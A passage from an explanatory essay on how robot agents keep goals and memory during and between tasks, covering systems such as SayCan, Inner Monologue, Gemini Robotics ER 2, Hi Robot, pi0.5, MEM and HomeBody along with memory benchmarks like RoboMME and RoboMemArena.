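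That description seems too generous, because the planner gave up only one means of reaching its goal. The goal, two blocks in the bowl, was possible throughout and stayed in the prompt as the planner had first written it. The planner also had a lot of help. The person supplied the aim, and the scene line included both the information that the block was too heavy and the question "What's your new plan?" The language model supplied the idea of a lighter block. Even so, trying another way after an obstacle is a central part of what Cohen and Levesque meant by a persistent goal, and SayCan could not reliably do it. A request for the purple block in particular would have been a harder test, because the planner would have had to recognise that the task was impossible, and either report this or substitute something else without saying so.

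Huang and colleagues don't give success rates for any of these behaviours, and they note that the consistency varied. The transcripts show what the planner could do in 2022, but not how often it did it. Current language models are far better at following a changed instruction, but the request would still be a line of text that the program passes to the model.

### After the last step

At the end of another run of the heavy-block task, a person asked the planner what was in the purple bowl. It correctly answered that the bowl held the red and blue blocks, and when asked about the purple block, it said that block was on the table. The record of the task was still in the prompt, so the planner could use it.

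From the request until "done", Inner Monologue kept a target, detected failed actions, and tried again or tried something else, which is most of what a persistent goal requires. The program stopped checking the target conditions after "done". If someone had tipped both blocks out of the bowl a minute later, the prompt would still have listed the task as complete, and the blocks would have stayed on the table until a person asked again.

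## How are current robot agents built?

Inner Monologue needed a language model, a set of trained skills, and a detector or a person to describe the kitchen. In many of the robot agents that companies built in 2025 and 2026, two models replace all of these. The planner is a large vision-language model that takes in camera images, splits the job into steps and checks whether each step is finished. A VLA carries out the steps. Because a VLA accepts ordinary sentences, the planner can write each step freely instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels as SayCan did.

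The main reason for having two models is speed. An arm needs new commands many times a second, and a model large enough to plan well is too slow to produce them. The planner can run more slowly because its output stays useful for longer. For example, "Put the banana peel in the green bin" is still the right instruction five seconds later, after the gripper has moved.

Google DeepMind's system is a good main case because the company has published a technical report on one version and sample code for the next. The September 2025 version pairs a planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, with a VLA, Gemini Robotics 1.5. "ER" stands for embodied reasoning, or reasoning about physical surroundings. In July 2026 the company released a new planner, ER 2, and a new VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced another VLA that November.

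According to Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the planner is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, and outputs only text. It acts by naming a tool, a function that the developer's program then runs. Its tools include web search and the VLA. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, note that a specialised grasping model or the robot's own control software can replace the VLA. In a demonstration with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, ER 2 fetches a snack by calling Spot's own functions for walking and moving its arm.

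### Sorting trash by local rules

*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) gives the example of a person asking a robot to sort objects into compost, recycling and trash bins according to local rules. Google's *Robotics with streaming*, a guide for developers who use ER 2, shows what messages such a job would involve. The objects and the city's rules below are invented.

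Before the person speaks, the developer's program opens a session, a connection to the model that stays open for the whole task and keeps everything sent over it. The program lists the available tools, giving each one's name, description and required inputs. Here, the tools include web search and `run_instruction`, which presumably sends a sentence to the VLA.

The program sends the person's request to the planner with a camera image. The planner first outputs a search for the local recycling rules. According to the returned text, this city composts food scraps and greasy cardboard, but paper cups go in the trash. The image shows a banana peel, a pizza box, a paper cup and three coloured bins. The planner uses the rules and the image to work out where each object goes, and calls `run_instruction` with "put the banana peel in the green bin".

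The program passes that sentence to the VLA, which starts moving the arm. The VLA also receives camera images and joint positions, but not the city's rules, the person's request or the list of objects still to sort. If the person swapped the compost and recycling bins at this point, the VLA would still aim for the green one.

After each tool call, the program sends the planner a response. For a simple action such as driving to a named place, the guide tells developers to make the planner wait until the robot has finished, so the response can report the result. A VLA often can't detect when it has finished, so the response to `run_instruction` may confirm only that the arm has started. In the guide's sample code, a placeholder function always reports success, and developers have to replace it with code for their own robot.

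The planner therefore has to learn from the camera that the peel is in the bin. But ER 2 doesn't respond to new video frames unless text or audio comes with them. Google solves this with a "heartbeat", a loop that sends the latest frame once a second with the same short paragraph of instructions. If the current step is going well, the model should call `ack`, short for "acknowledge". If the step is complete, it should call `run_instruction` with the next one. If the overall goal is achieved, it should call `reset` and inform the user.

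While the arm carries the peel, the planner calls `ack` every second. When a frame shows the peel in the bin, the planner calls `run_instruction` with "put the pizza box in the green bin". Once the cup is in the trash, the planner calls `reset` and writes the person a message, which a separate program can turn into speech.

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, reports that ER 2 can handle sequences that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. She doesn't define a decision, but if each heartbeat counts as one, a five-minute job at one heartbeat a second would include 300, most of them to let the arm carry on.

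### The heartbeat as a source of persistence

The heartbeat, more than any other part, makes this system appear to have a goal. It is only a few lines of code in an endless loop, which make the planner compare the state of the room with the task once a second, whatever has just happened. SayCan never made that comparison, and Inner Monologue made it only between skills. Without the heartbeat, the VLA could drop the peel on the floor and the planner would output nothing until someone spoke.

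Cohen and Levesque's agent keeps a goal until it believes that the goal is achieved or impossible. The heartbeat text covers only the first case. If the green bin is full, the step is neither going well nor complete, and the overall goal is not achieved, so none of the instructions applies. A current model would probably respond sensibly, such as by telling the person, but that would come from its general training and not from a rule in the program. Developers can add more cases. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can also halt a humanoid when a person comes near and resume once the area is clear.

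The heartbeat text refers to "the overall goal" without stating it, and the person's request may appear only once, near the start of the session. Google's *Session management with Live API*, which covers the service that ER 2's streaming version runs on, gives a two-minute limit for sessions with audio and video. Developers can remove the limit by turning on compression, which keeps a sliding window of recent material and drops the oldest first. In a long job, the request could drop out of the model's input while the heartbeat still refers to the overall goal. A careful developer would save the request and resend it at intervals.

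Leaving the history uncompressed can also cause problems. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* warns that if the history exceeds the model's limit, the model may slow down or hallucinate, or the service may end the session.

### How ER 2 judges that a step has begun or ended

In the program, a step begins when the planner issues it. ER 2 judges from the video whether the arm has started the step and whether it has finished. Inner Monologue's detector compared an image from before a skill with one from after it. ER 2 follows the action in between, so it can catch a spill or a slip while the arm is still moving.

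The relevant ability is the moment-finding described earlier, where ER 2 was off by an average of 0.96 seconds in Hansen and Xu's test. That is about one frame, since the service accepts at most one frame a second. A one-second delay doesn't matter when a robot is putting a banana peel in a bin, but it could cause a robot pouring coffee to overfill the cup.

ER 2 is much weaker at estimating how far along a task is. This may matter less than it seems, because the heartbeat requires only a rough judgment of whether the work is going well, a step is complete or the whole job is complete. A planner can judge this without knowing whether the arm is 30% or 50% of the way through a step.

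A correct judgment can also arrive too late. Google DeepMind tested ER 1.5 on recordings of robot runs, querying it five times a second and scoring each frame on the latest answer available by then. If a model took three seconds to detect that the peel was still in the gripper, the peel might already be in the bin when the answer came. The company found that models often took too long to be useful in real time.

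A single camera is often not enough either. In one of the company's examples, the robot has to put a packet of biscuits on a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no single view shows whether it has succeeded.

The VLA can make some of these judgments itself when it writes notes before moving. In one run, a humanoid was packing objects into a bag. After it grasped a tennis ball, the VLA's next note was about putting the ball in the bag. Later, a water bottle slipped from the right hand and landed near the left, and the next note was to pick it up with the left hand. The robot recovered without help from a planner. In a two-level system, the VLA can handle this kind of slip within a step, while the planner deals with problems that call for a different step.

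### How much does the planner add?

Google DeepMind compared three versions of its 2025 system on eight long tasks, four on ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot, and four on a pair of Franka industrial arms. The first was the VLA alone, which wrote notes before it moved. The second added Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, as the planner. The third instead used ER 1.5 as the planner, which the company had trained further to reason about physical surroundings. The main measure was a progress score, which gives partial credit for each part of a task.

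The VLA alone scored at most 44%, while the system with ER 1.5 often scored close to 80%. On the more complex tasks, the ER 1.5 version scored nearly twice as high as the Flash version.

The comparison with the VLA alone is a little unfair because three of the eight tasks called for a web search, and a VLA without a search tool has to guess. Those tasks were sorting trash, finding the ingredients for a mushroom risotto, and picking out food that a vegetarian with a nut allergy couldn't eat. The comparison between the two planners is more informative because both used the same VLA. The company also analysed why subtasks failed.

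| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Subtask ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA failed to complete the subtask | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points between the two systems. The VLA also failed less often, although both systems used the same one. ER 1.5's instructions may have been worded in a way that was easier for the VLA to follow, or the drop may be due to chance.

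A failure rate of 22% is still high for a long job. One task, putting blocks in a drawer, has nine steps. If each step succeeds 78% of the time and failures are independent, only about 11% of runs would complete all nine without a failure, though a planner that detects a failure can try again.

The progress score can also be generous. In the nut allergy task, a robot earns a third of the marks for putting the sardines in the basket, a third for the granola, and a third for doing nothing unrelated, so a robot that never moved would apparently score 33%. The company had also given the VLA extra training on the Franka arms to make it more reliable on long tasks, so those four results don't show how the general model would perform on a new robot.

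Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 performed better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, in three settings: with a VLA on a real robot, with a VLA in simulation, and with a person steering the robot by remote control. The third is a useful test because a person rarely gets the movements wrong, so most errors should come from the planner.

### Hi Robot and its one-second timer

The robotics company Physical Intelligence built a two-level system with a much simpler loop, described in *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025). Both levels started as copies of the same vision-language model, which has 3 billion parameters. The company trained one copy to turn a person's request and the current camera images into a short command, such as "pick up one piece of lettuce", and the other to be a VLA that carries out the command.

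Hi Robot's planner runs again whenever a second has passed or the person speaks, and each time it produces the command that best fits the latest images. Once the lettuce is on the bread, the images have changed, so the planner moves on to the cheese. No part of the system checks whether a command is complete. Shi and colleagues considered adding such a check but found that the timer worked well.

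The planner was trained on recordings of remote-controlled robots, cut into skills lasting one to three seconds. Another vision-language model then generated requests that could have led to each skill, such as "Can you add some lettuce for me?"

Hi Robot was tested on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, with 20 trials per task for each method and an evaluator who did not know which method was running. On average, its commands matched what the person wanted over 40% more often than those of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model, in the same role. GPT-4o tended to lose track of the situation once the robot started moving, and once gave it the command "pick up bermuda triangle".

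The VLA alone often repeated behavior from its training, such as clearing everything off a table when the person wanted only the trash removed. It still did worse than the two-level system after being trained on the same invented requests. When an expert chose the commands, the VLA carried them out almost perfectly. Most of the errors were therefore in choosing what to do, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash in Google DeepMind's tests.

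Hi Robot can return to a task after an interruption, but it may need a person to tell it when. If the person says "leave it alone", the planner immediately changes its command. Once the robot has complied, the person can signal that it may return to the earlier request. The system keeps that request available, which a bare policy does not do.

### One model that plans and moves

Shi and colleagues wrote that nothing fundamental required two separate models. Two months later, the same company described a system that uses one. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, trained a single model to predict a subtask in words and then the movements for that subtask. Their formula, with words in place of most of the symbols, is:

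```
P( actions, subtask | observations, request )
    = P( subtask | observations, request )
    × P( actions | observations, subtask )
```

"Observations" means the current camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and the speed of its base. Given the request "put away the dishes", the model might first write "pick up the plate". It then follows that instruction by producing a chunk of movements, at 50 commands a second. The model writes instructions less often than it produces chunks of movements.

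The last line of the formula does not include the request, so π0.5 computes movements only from the subtask, just as Google DeepMind's VLA works from a sentence about a green bin without the recycling rules. Planning and movement are still separate steps, but the same model now produces the subtask and then takes it as input. Most of its parameters are used for both steps, and a smaller added set is specialised for movement. Engineers can read the subtasks or replace them with their own, but they can't swap in a newer planner, as Google DeepMind did, without retraining a network that also moves the arms.

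Black and colleagues trained a robot model partly on about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing housework. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including other robots and the web. For the planning step, they also had people direct a robot through household jobs one spoken command at a time. The model put dishes in sinks and laundry in baskets in three homes that were not in its training data. These tasks usually took two to five minutes, and the longest demonstrations, cleaning a whole kitchen or bedroom, took 10 to 15 minutes.

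The formula has no term for earlier events. π0.5 keeps no list of completed steps, so it has to infer what remains to be done from what it sees in the room. This works quite well for dishes. If someone takes a plate back out of the sink, the next image will show it on the counter, and the robot will probably put it back. SayCan could easily move on, because "pick up the plate" would already be on its list of completed steps. In this narrow sense, a system that keeps no record of its progress can be more persistent than one that does.

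It would also put the plate back if the person had taken it out to use. The images don't help much when progress isn't visible, such as when a recipe needs two spoonfuls of salt and the robot has already added one.

In a later model, π0.7, the company changed the information passed between the levels. A diagram from Physical Intelligence shows a high-level policy turning the task into subtask instructions while the robot works. The VLA also receives subgoal images, which show how the scene should look after the next stretch of work, and a memory of recent observations. People can coach the robot through a new task step by step, and engineers can then use those sessions to train a high-level policy to run the task without coaching, as The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains.

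A subgoal image is a bit like the goal statement in STRIPS, because it describes a state of the world rather than an action. But PLANEX1 tested whether its goal statement was true before deciding what to do next. In π0.7, the image is an input that guides the robot's movements, and it covers only a small part of the job.

### Several robots on one job

Developers can connect ER 2 to several robots in two ways. In the first, the robots share a session, which they use to report on the task and hand each other subtasks. One planner then has the request and the whole history, and if the person says "never mind", the planner receives that message for every robot at once. However, a session accepts only one video frame a second, which two robots would presumably have to share.

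In the second, each robot has its own planner, and the planners exchange messages. Google's guide includes a tool called `send_message` that speaks a sentence aloud and delivers it to the user or to another robot by name. The guide's example name is "duo", and Hansen and Xu show a demonstration in which Apollo 2, a humanoid from Apptronik, works with a two-armed Franka robot called the F3 Duo. The product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describes robots that recognise each other's physical strengths and divide up the work themselves.

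Separate planners make it harder to cancel a job. Suppose a person asks the humanoid to get a parcel ready, and its planner sends the Duo the message "pack the box on your table". The Duo's planner now has a target but may not have the reason for it. If the person then tells the humanoid to cancel the job, the Duo will keep packing until it receives another message.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes anticipated this problem in their 1990 paper. In their theory, a team member who privately concludes that a shared goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant must try to tell the rest of the team. The `send_message` tool lets robots do this but doesn't require it. The humanoid's planner will produce the message only if a developer told it to in the prompt or its training makes that likely.

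### What each design stores, and for how long

None of these systems relies on changing its models' parameters during a job. Everything specific to the job is in the text and images that the program passes to the models, so the goal lasts only as long as the program keeps supplying it. With ER 2, the program also has to keep reconnecting, because Google limits each connection to about ten minutes. It rejoins the session with a saved token, which expires two hours after the session last ended.

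The table shows where each design stores the request, the plan and the record of progress, and when it loses them. Some of the entries about when a design loses this information are inferences from each model's inputs.

| Design | Request | Plan | Record of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 with ER 1.5 | In the planner's input, until the program ends or clears it | In the planner's input; the planner revises it during the job | In the planner's input, until the program clears it; the VLA's own notes go when its run ends |
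| ER 2 in a live session | In the session history, until compression drops it or the session ends for good | In the session history, with the same limits; the VLA holds the current step until the next one replaces it | Tool calls, results and video frames in the session history; compression drops the oldest first |
| Hi Robot | In the planner's input, until the person changes it or the program ends | Only the current command, which the planner replaces about once a second | No stored record; the planner relies on the current images |
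| π0.5 | In the model's input, until the person changes it or the program ends | Only the current subtask, until the model predicts the next | No stored record; the model relies on the current images |
| π0.7 | In the high-level policy's input, until the person changes it or the program ends | The current subtask and subgoal images, until new ones replace them | Recent observations, which newer ones presumably push out |

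## What does a robot remember during a task?

A pot of soup looks the same before and after someone adds salt, so π0.5, which keeps no record of its progress, may add salt twice or not at all. Other models have a task memory, which lets them act differently depending on whether they have already added the salt.

A robot can also confuse two moments only seconds apart if their camera images are identical. Shah, Jenamani and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Short-Term Memory of Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Tasks*, designed a task in which a robot takes a piece of fruit from one of two saucers, washes it in the sink and returns it to the same saucer. When the gripper is holding the fruit just above a saucer, the image is the same whether the robot has just picked the fruit up or is about to put it down. On a real robot, a policy without memory never completed the task. PRISM, their policy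 with up to two minutes of memory, completed it 30% of the time.

### How much is a memory worth?

A full video of the job would settle such questions, but a robot can't process all of it in time to choose its next movement. It has to keep some things and drop others. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Divide-and-Remember*, define the best memory as the one that gives the most information about the right action beyond what the robot can already see:

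```
I(a; m | o) = H(a | o) − H(a | o, m)
```

Here o is the current observation, a is the action that an expert would take next, and m is the memory. The vertical bar means "given". H measures uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain outcome has none. The conditional mutual information, I(a; m | o), is how much the memory reduces uncertainty about the action once the robot has looked at the scene.

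Suppose that, when the robot sees this pot, the soup is unsalted half of the time. The robot should add salt if the soup is unsalted and stir if it's already salted, so the image alone leaves one bit of uncertainty about the right action. An accurate note about the salt removes that uncertainty, while a note about the colour of the dish towel removes none of it. If the salt note is wrong one time in ten, it removes only about 0.53 bits.

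Whatever the memory leaves out is lost to the policy:

```
I(a; h | o) = I(a; m | o) + I(a; h | o, m)
```

The new symbol h is the full history of observations and actions. The left side is everything the history could add to the current image. The right side splits this into the part the memory keeps and the part it loses. The left side is the same for every memory design, so the design that keeps the most also loses the least. A rule that saves the frames with the most changed pixels can do badly by this standard, because it would save the moment when someone switched on a light but might miss the press of a button.

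Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real robot, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Yu and colleagues instead train the memory and the policy together to predict the demonstrator's actions, which in principle raises a lower bound on I(a; m | o).

The definition is less helpful for a memory that overwrites itself. It judges the memory by the current action, but the robot may not need to know where a cup is until ten minutes later. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mem4Act* that two histories can require the same action now but different actions later. Training on actions alone therefore does little to make a memory retain the difference between them.

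### MEM: recent video and a running summary

Physical Intelligence's answer was to store recent and older events in different forms. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added both to π0.6, a successor to π0.5. A robot correcting a slipped grasp needs a detailed view of the last few seconds, whereas most of what it needs from ten minutes ago fits in a sentence. MEM therefore keeps compressed video of recent moments and a text summary of everything earlier. In words, its two levels compute:

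```
high level:  P( subtask, new summary | current images, old summary, request )
low level:   P( actions | recent video, subtask, request )
```

The request appears in both lines, whereas π0.5 computes its movements from the subtask alone.

In the first stage of training, the video had six frames, one second apart. For some tasks, the researchers later extended it to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. The part of the model that processes images divides each frame into small patches. At every fourth layer, it also compares each patch with the same patch in earlier frames. It then drops the earlier frames and passes on only the result for the current one. The rest of the model receives no more data than it would from a single picture, but that data reflects what has just happened.

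The high level writes the summary. Given a summary of a plate put away in a cabinet and an image of a bowl in the gripper, it produces a new summary that includes the bowl. Torne and colleagues trained the high level on examples made from recorded robot runs with a label for each subtask. They gave a language model the labels, marked as successes or failures, and asked it to summarise briefly whatever still mattered for the rest of the job. For example, three bowls of different colours in the top right cabinet became "three bowls".

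A simpler design would list every subtask instruction so far, much as SayCan did. Torne and colleagues found that this worked significantly worse. People rarely miss when they demonstrate a task, so "pick up bowl" usually appears only once in a training run. If a robot misses twice, its list contains that instruction three times, unlike most of its training data. MEM's summary avoids this repetition because it stays the same until the robot has the bowl.

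However, leaving out failures removes evidence that a goal is impossible. Cohen and Levesque's agent may drop a goal it believes is impossible, and twenty failed grasps would be good evidence of that. But about a minute after the last attempt, neither the video nor the summary would include any of them.

Recent failures remain in the video, and the robot can learn from them. To succeed in one test, it had to open a fridge within four grasps, with no visible sign of which side the hinge was on. Torne and colleagues trained two policies on the same human corrections, one with memory and one without. The policy with memory learned to try the other side after a failure, while the other had no record of what it had already tried.

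### Fifteen minutes in a kitchen

The two longest tests lasted up to fifteen minutes. In one, the robot fetched ingredients and cookware for a recipe from places named in the request, such as a fridge or a drawer. It had trained on 42 recipes, and the researchers tested it on five of them in unfamiliar kitchens. In the other, it cleaned a kitchen by wiping the counter, washing both sides of the dishes and putting food away. This involved about eight subtasks. The researchers ran each policy ten times per recipe or task.

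π0.6 struggled with both jobs without memory, and MEM did significantly better. Both kinds of memory were needed. Without the video, the robot sometimes got stuck wiping a surface or washing a plate, because it couldn't tell how long it had been doing so. The text let it keep track of the recipe and remember to close doors it had opened.

In some shorter tests, the policy without memory performed at about chance. When a person hid an object in one of four drawers, it chose the right drawer about 25% of the time. When the task was to add exactly two scoops of coffee, it decided correctly whether to add another about half the time. MEM was reliable at this kind of recall, and it was the only design tested that did well across all the memory tasks. One alternative averaged all the past images together and had trouble recalling where several mugs had been. Another stored only the robot's own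 joint positions, which helped it remember its own movements but not which drawer a person had used.

### A text memory that also names the next step

Xu, Li and Ye (2026), in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a text memory that includes the robot's next step as well as its completed ones. Their main example is a simulated robot that has to pick up a radio, press its button and put it back on the table. After picking up the radio, the version without memory went straight to putting it back. The version with memory differed in that its text listed pressing the button as the next step.

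Memory raised the average share of stages completed from 30.0% to 40.0% on the radio task and from 41.7% to 63.9% on sorting a parcel. On a short pick-and-place task with a real robot, the share rose only from 62.5% to 66.3%, or one more success in 20 trials at three of the four stages. Memory also did little to improve the robot's movements. The robot pressed the radio's button successfully only 10% of the time, even though its memory contained the right step.

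This summary, unlike MEM's, can include a failure. After a missed grasp, it can record that the object is not secure, and the planner then commands the arm to reopen the gripper and try again.

### Salting the soup, with one mistake

Suppose a robot with this kind of memory gets the request "Make lentil soup. Put the lentils in the pot, add two spoonfuls of salt, pour in the stock and turn on the stove." The details below are invented, but the memory follows Xu and colleagues' format.

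| What happens | Memory afterwards |
|---|---|
| The robot receives the request | (empty) |
| The lentils go into the pot | I put the lentils in the pot, and I am going to add the first spoonful of salt. |
| The first spoonful goes in | I put the lentils and one spoonful of salt in the pot, and I am going to add the second spoonful. |
| The spoon hits the rim, and the salt falls behind the pot | I put the lentils and two spoonfuls of salt in the pot, and I am going to pour in the stock. |
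| The stock goes in | I put the lentils, salt and stock in the pot, and I am going to turn on the stove. |
| The stove comes on | I made the lentil soup. |

In the fourth row, the count in memory includes a spoonful of salt that never reached the pot. The planner relies on that count, so it moves on to the stock. By the next row, compression has removed the number of spoonfuls, so a person reading the memory could no longer find the error. Xu and colleagues' program stops when the memory indicates that the task is complete, so the robot finishes after adding only half the salt, and the task is recorded as a success.

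If the lentils had missed the pot instead, the next image would have shown them on the counter, and the planner could have corrected the record. Salt leaves no such evidence. By Yu and colleagues' measure, a memory is most valuable when the image helps least, which is also when a later image is least likely to reveal an error.

The opposite error would have led to too much salt. It may be less common, since the *FailBench* tests found that a strong vision-language model tended to assume success when images were unclear.

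### What the benchmarks require robots to recall

Researchers have built several sets of tasks that a robot can't do reliably from the current image alone. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) has 16 tabletop tasks for a simulated arm, in which the right action for the same image can differ depending on what happened earlier. Shah and colleagues built ReMemBench, which has eight simulated kitchen tasks, to test PRISM. Lei, Song and colleagues (2026) created 26 longer tasks for *RoboMemArena*. By their count, 104 of the 151 subtasks depend on something no longer visible.

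| Benchmark | What the robot has to recall |
|---|---|
| RoboMME | How many times it has done something; where a covered object is; which object it saw singled out earlier; how a demonstrated movement went |
| ReMemBench | Where an object is when out of view; when to carry out a delayed action; which container an object came from; how many objects remain |
| RoboMemArena | Which objects it has moved, and between which containers; what is in a closed drawer; how many times it has poured; how an earlier step turned out |

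Robots are still far behind people on these tasks. On RoboMME, people succeeded 90.5% of the time, though they only had to choose each next step from a list while a program made the movements. π0.5 succeeded 17.9% of the time without memory, and Dai and colleagues' best version with memory reached 44.5%. When the simulator supplied the correct next step and its location in the image, success rose to 84.1%. Most of the failures therefore came from errors about what to do next or where to do it.

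Movement is a bigger obstacle on RoboMemArena, where the success rate reached only 46.1% even with correct subtasks. π0.5 succeeded 21.5% of the time, and in tasks with several drawers it sometimes opened the same one repeatedly. Lei and colleagues' own system, which stores recent frames and selected images of earlier events, succeeded 38.5% of the time. Without the images of earlier events, its success rate fell to 17.7%.

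The best form of memory depends on the task. On RoboMME, memory stored as short text instructions had 95% success at repeating a pick-and-place action the right number of times, compared with 87% for stored images. For copying a pattern from a video, stored images reached 54% and text only 13%. *MomentMem* (2026) introduces nine tasks that depend on brief visual details that are hard to put into words. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) bases a task's later requirements on what the robot did earlier, so the robot can find its own way through the task.

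ReMemBench's delayed actions seem closest to a test of lasting goals. A robot has to turn on a stove, wait for a set time and turn it off. Psychologists would call this prospective memory, or remembering to carry out an intention later. PRISM succeeded 77% of the time on one such task, but it received the instruction at every step, so it had to remember when it had turned the stove on but not that it was supposed to turn it off.

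### Hidden memory

A model can also store the past as numbers that people can't read, which it learns to produce during training. The advantage is that this hidden memory can stay the same size however long the task lasts. On four ReMemBench tasks, two older designs of this kind did worse than PRISM, which succeeded 41% of the time. An LSTM, a network from the 1990s that updates its memory at every step, succeeded 12% of the time, and the more recent Mamba succeeded 25% of the time. On RoboMME, π0.5 did barely better with the hidden memories that Dai and colleagues added than with no memory.

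Training seems to be a large part of the problem. *ReMem-VLA* (2026) reports 94.5% success for a hidden memory on four tasks, but three of them last only about 300 frames and come from an older benchmark that Dai and colleagues describe as nearly solved. Zhang and colleagues' Mem4Act is stronger evidence because it reached 49.9% on RoboMME. They first trained the memory to answer questions about the past and to reconstruct visual features of important moments, then trained it together with the policy. On four real tasks with blocks, Mem4Act succeeded in 81.5% of trials, compared with 42.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no training on these tasks.

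Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of a wrong memory by replacing the robot's history with one from another run of the same task, while keeping the current images and instruction. The success rate fell from 49.9% to 16.1%, slightly below the 17.9% that π0.5 achieves with no memory. A whole false history is a much larger error than one miscounted spoonful, but the result suggests that a policy trained to rely on its memory may not use the images to correct it. A person also can't read a hidden memory to find the error.

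### Retrieving moments from the past

A robot can also store its whole history and retrieve only the parts relevant to the current step. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HALO, which does this for tasks of up to eight minutes. HALO stores an encoded version of every past observation and action. At each step, it scores these entries for relevance to the current image and the instruction, and uses only the few with the highest scores. In one test, using eight entries worked best, with 52% success, compared with 40% for four and 33% for sixteen, so retrieving more of the past can make the robot perform worse.

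HALO succeeded 41% of the time on four simulated tasks, compared with 22% for a standard model that could use the whole history and 18% for a policy that relied on a vision-language model's guidance alone. The last policy stored text summaries written by the vision-language model, and it never succeeded at heating a stove for a set time, perhaps because the summaries left out the timing.

The 18% result is weak evidence against MEM, which learns to write its own summaries and also has recent video. HALO also benefits from vision-language models, but only during training, when they help generate questions about its past that it learns to answer. Without this training, its success rate fell to 31%. On real robots, HALO succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 36% for the standard model.

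Yu and colleagues' system retrieves small patches of past images instead of whole moments. It repeatedly compares groups of patches and keeps the most useful ones until 64 remain. With memories of equal size, it scored 38.6% on RoboMME, compared with 32.2% for the best hidden memory tested. Its advantage was largest when the robot needed a particular fact from the past, such as how a gripper had held a cube in a video. Hidden memory did as well or better at tracking something that kept changing, such as a count or the time elapsed. A real robot succeeded in 35 of 40 trials with the patches, compared with 22 with evenly spaced frames and 3 with no memory.

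### When the memory is cleared, and where the goal is

None of these memories is designed to outlast the task, unlike the maps and event records that some robots also have. MEM's video memory drops each frame within about a minute, and PRISM's window covers about the last two minutes. MEM's summary can last the whole episode, although compression removes details sooner. Xu and colleagues' memory starts empty with every new task. HALO, Mem4Act and Yu and colleagues' system use only the current episode's history. Torne and colleagues leave memory lasting weeks or months to future work.

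In all of these systems, the program supplies the request as a separate input throughout the task. When Yu and colleagues added the words of the instruction to the material that their system's memory could select from, the success rate fell by 6.6 percentage points. This fits their definition, because the policy already had the instruction, so a second copy took up space without adding information about the right action.

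In the soup example, if someone erased the robot's memory after the first spoonful of salt but left the request, the robot would still be making lentil soup. It would see the lentils in the pot and probably carry on from there, with no record of the salt. If someone erased only the request, the robot would still have a record of the lentils and one spoonful of salt, plus an intention to add another. A language model could guess how lentil soup usually continues, but it would have no record of what this person had asked for. The planner derived the goal-like line "I am going to add the second spoonful" from the request and will replace it as soon as that step is recorded as done.

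## What does a robot remember between tasks?

Engineers also build memories that outlast a task, so that a household robot doesn't have to search for the salt again every morning. Spatial memory is a stored map of places and objects, and episodic memory is a searchable record of past events with their times and places. Many systems combine them, because answering a question such as "where did you last see my keys?" requires both.

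### Medicine in a drawer

Someone in a kitchen asks a humanoid robot to get the medicine they have forgotten and to throw out a spoiled carton. The medicine is out of sight in a drawer. The robot opens the drawer with its right hand, takes out the medicine and hands it over, then throws out the carton with its left hand.

*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, used GPT-6 Astra as the planner for a Unitree G1 robot. Astra chooses directly from a library of skills, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer, and each skill returns its result. The system has no vision-language-action (VLA) model.

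The robot had explored the kitchen before the request, told only that it was a kitchen robot and should look around. Astra chose where it should go, and the program saved camera images, laser scans, joint positions and wide-angle phone video. Astra then used these data to build a digital twin, a simulated three-dimensional copy of the kitchen, which helps it reason about places outside the robot's view. The planner later used the saved views to find the right drawer.

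The demonstration shows that these steps can work together in an unfamiliar kitchen, but not how often they do. Researchers often present whole systems this way. For example, *HoloAgent-0* (2026), which describes a system that gives humanoids and other robots a 3D spatial memory, reports success rates for navigation but only example runs for complete jobs, because no standard test covers such varied hardware.

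HomeBody kept information about the drawer from exploring, but it had no reason to open the drawer until a person gave it one. A different person could have used the same saved views to ask for a spoon.

### Putting objects on a map

SLAM, short for simultaneous localisation and mapping, turns the laser scans into a map. A robot needs a map to work out where it is and needs to know where it is to draw the map, so SLAM does both together. After each movement, the program estimates the robot's new position, then shifts and turns the latest scan until it lines up with the walls already on the map. It uses this alignment to correct the position, then adds anything new to the map. Small errors build up, so the program also looks for places the robot has seen before and uses them to correct the whole route.

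The result is a map of free and occupied space, with the robot's pose (its position and heading) at every moment. This map doesn't identify objects such as keys. To add them, engineers often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that an image and a phrase describing it get similar numbers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes DynaMem, which attaches image features to small cubes of space. A search for "keys" returns the cubes that match best. The map in *Which Objects Stay?* (2026) stores whole objects instead of cubes.

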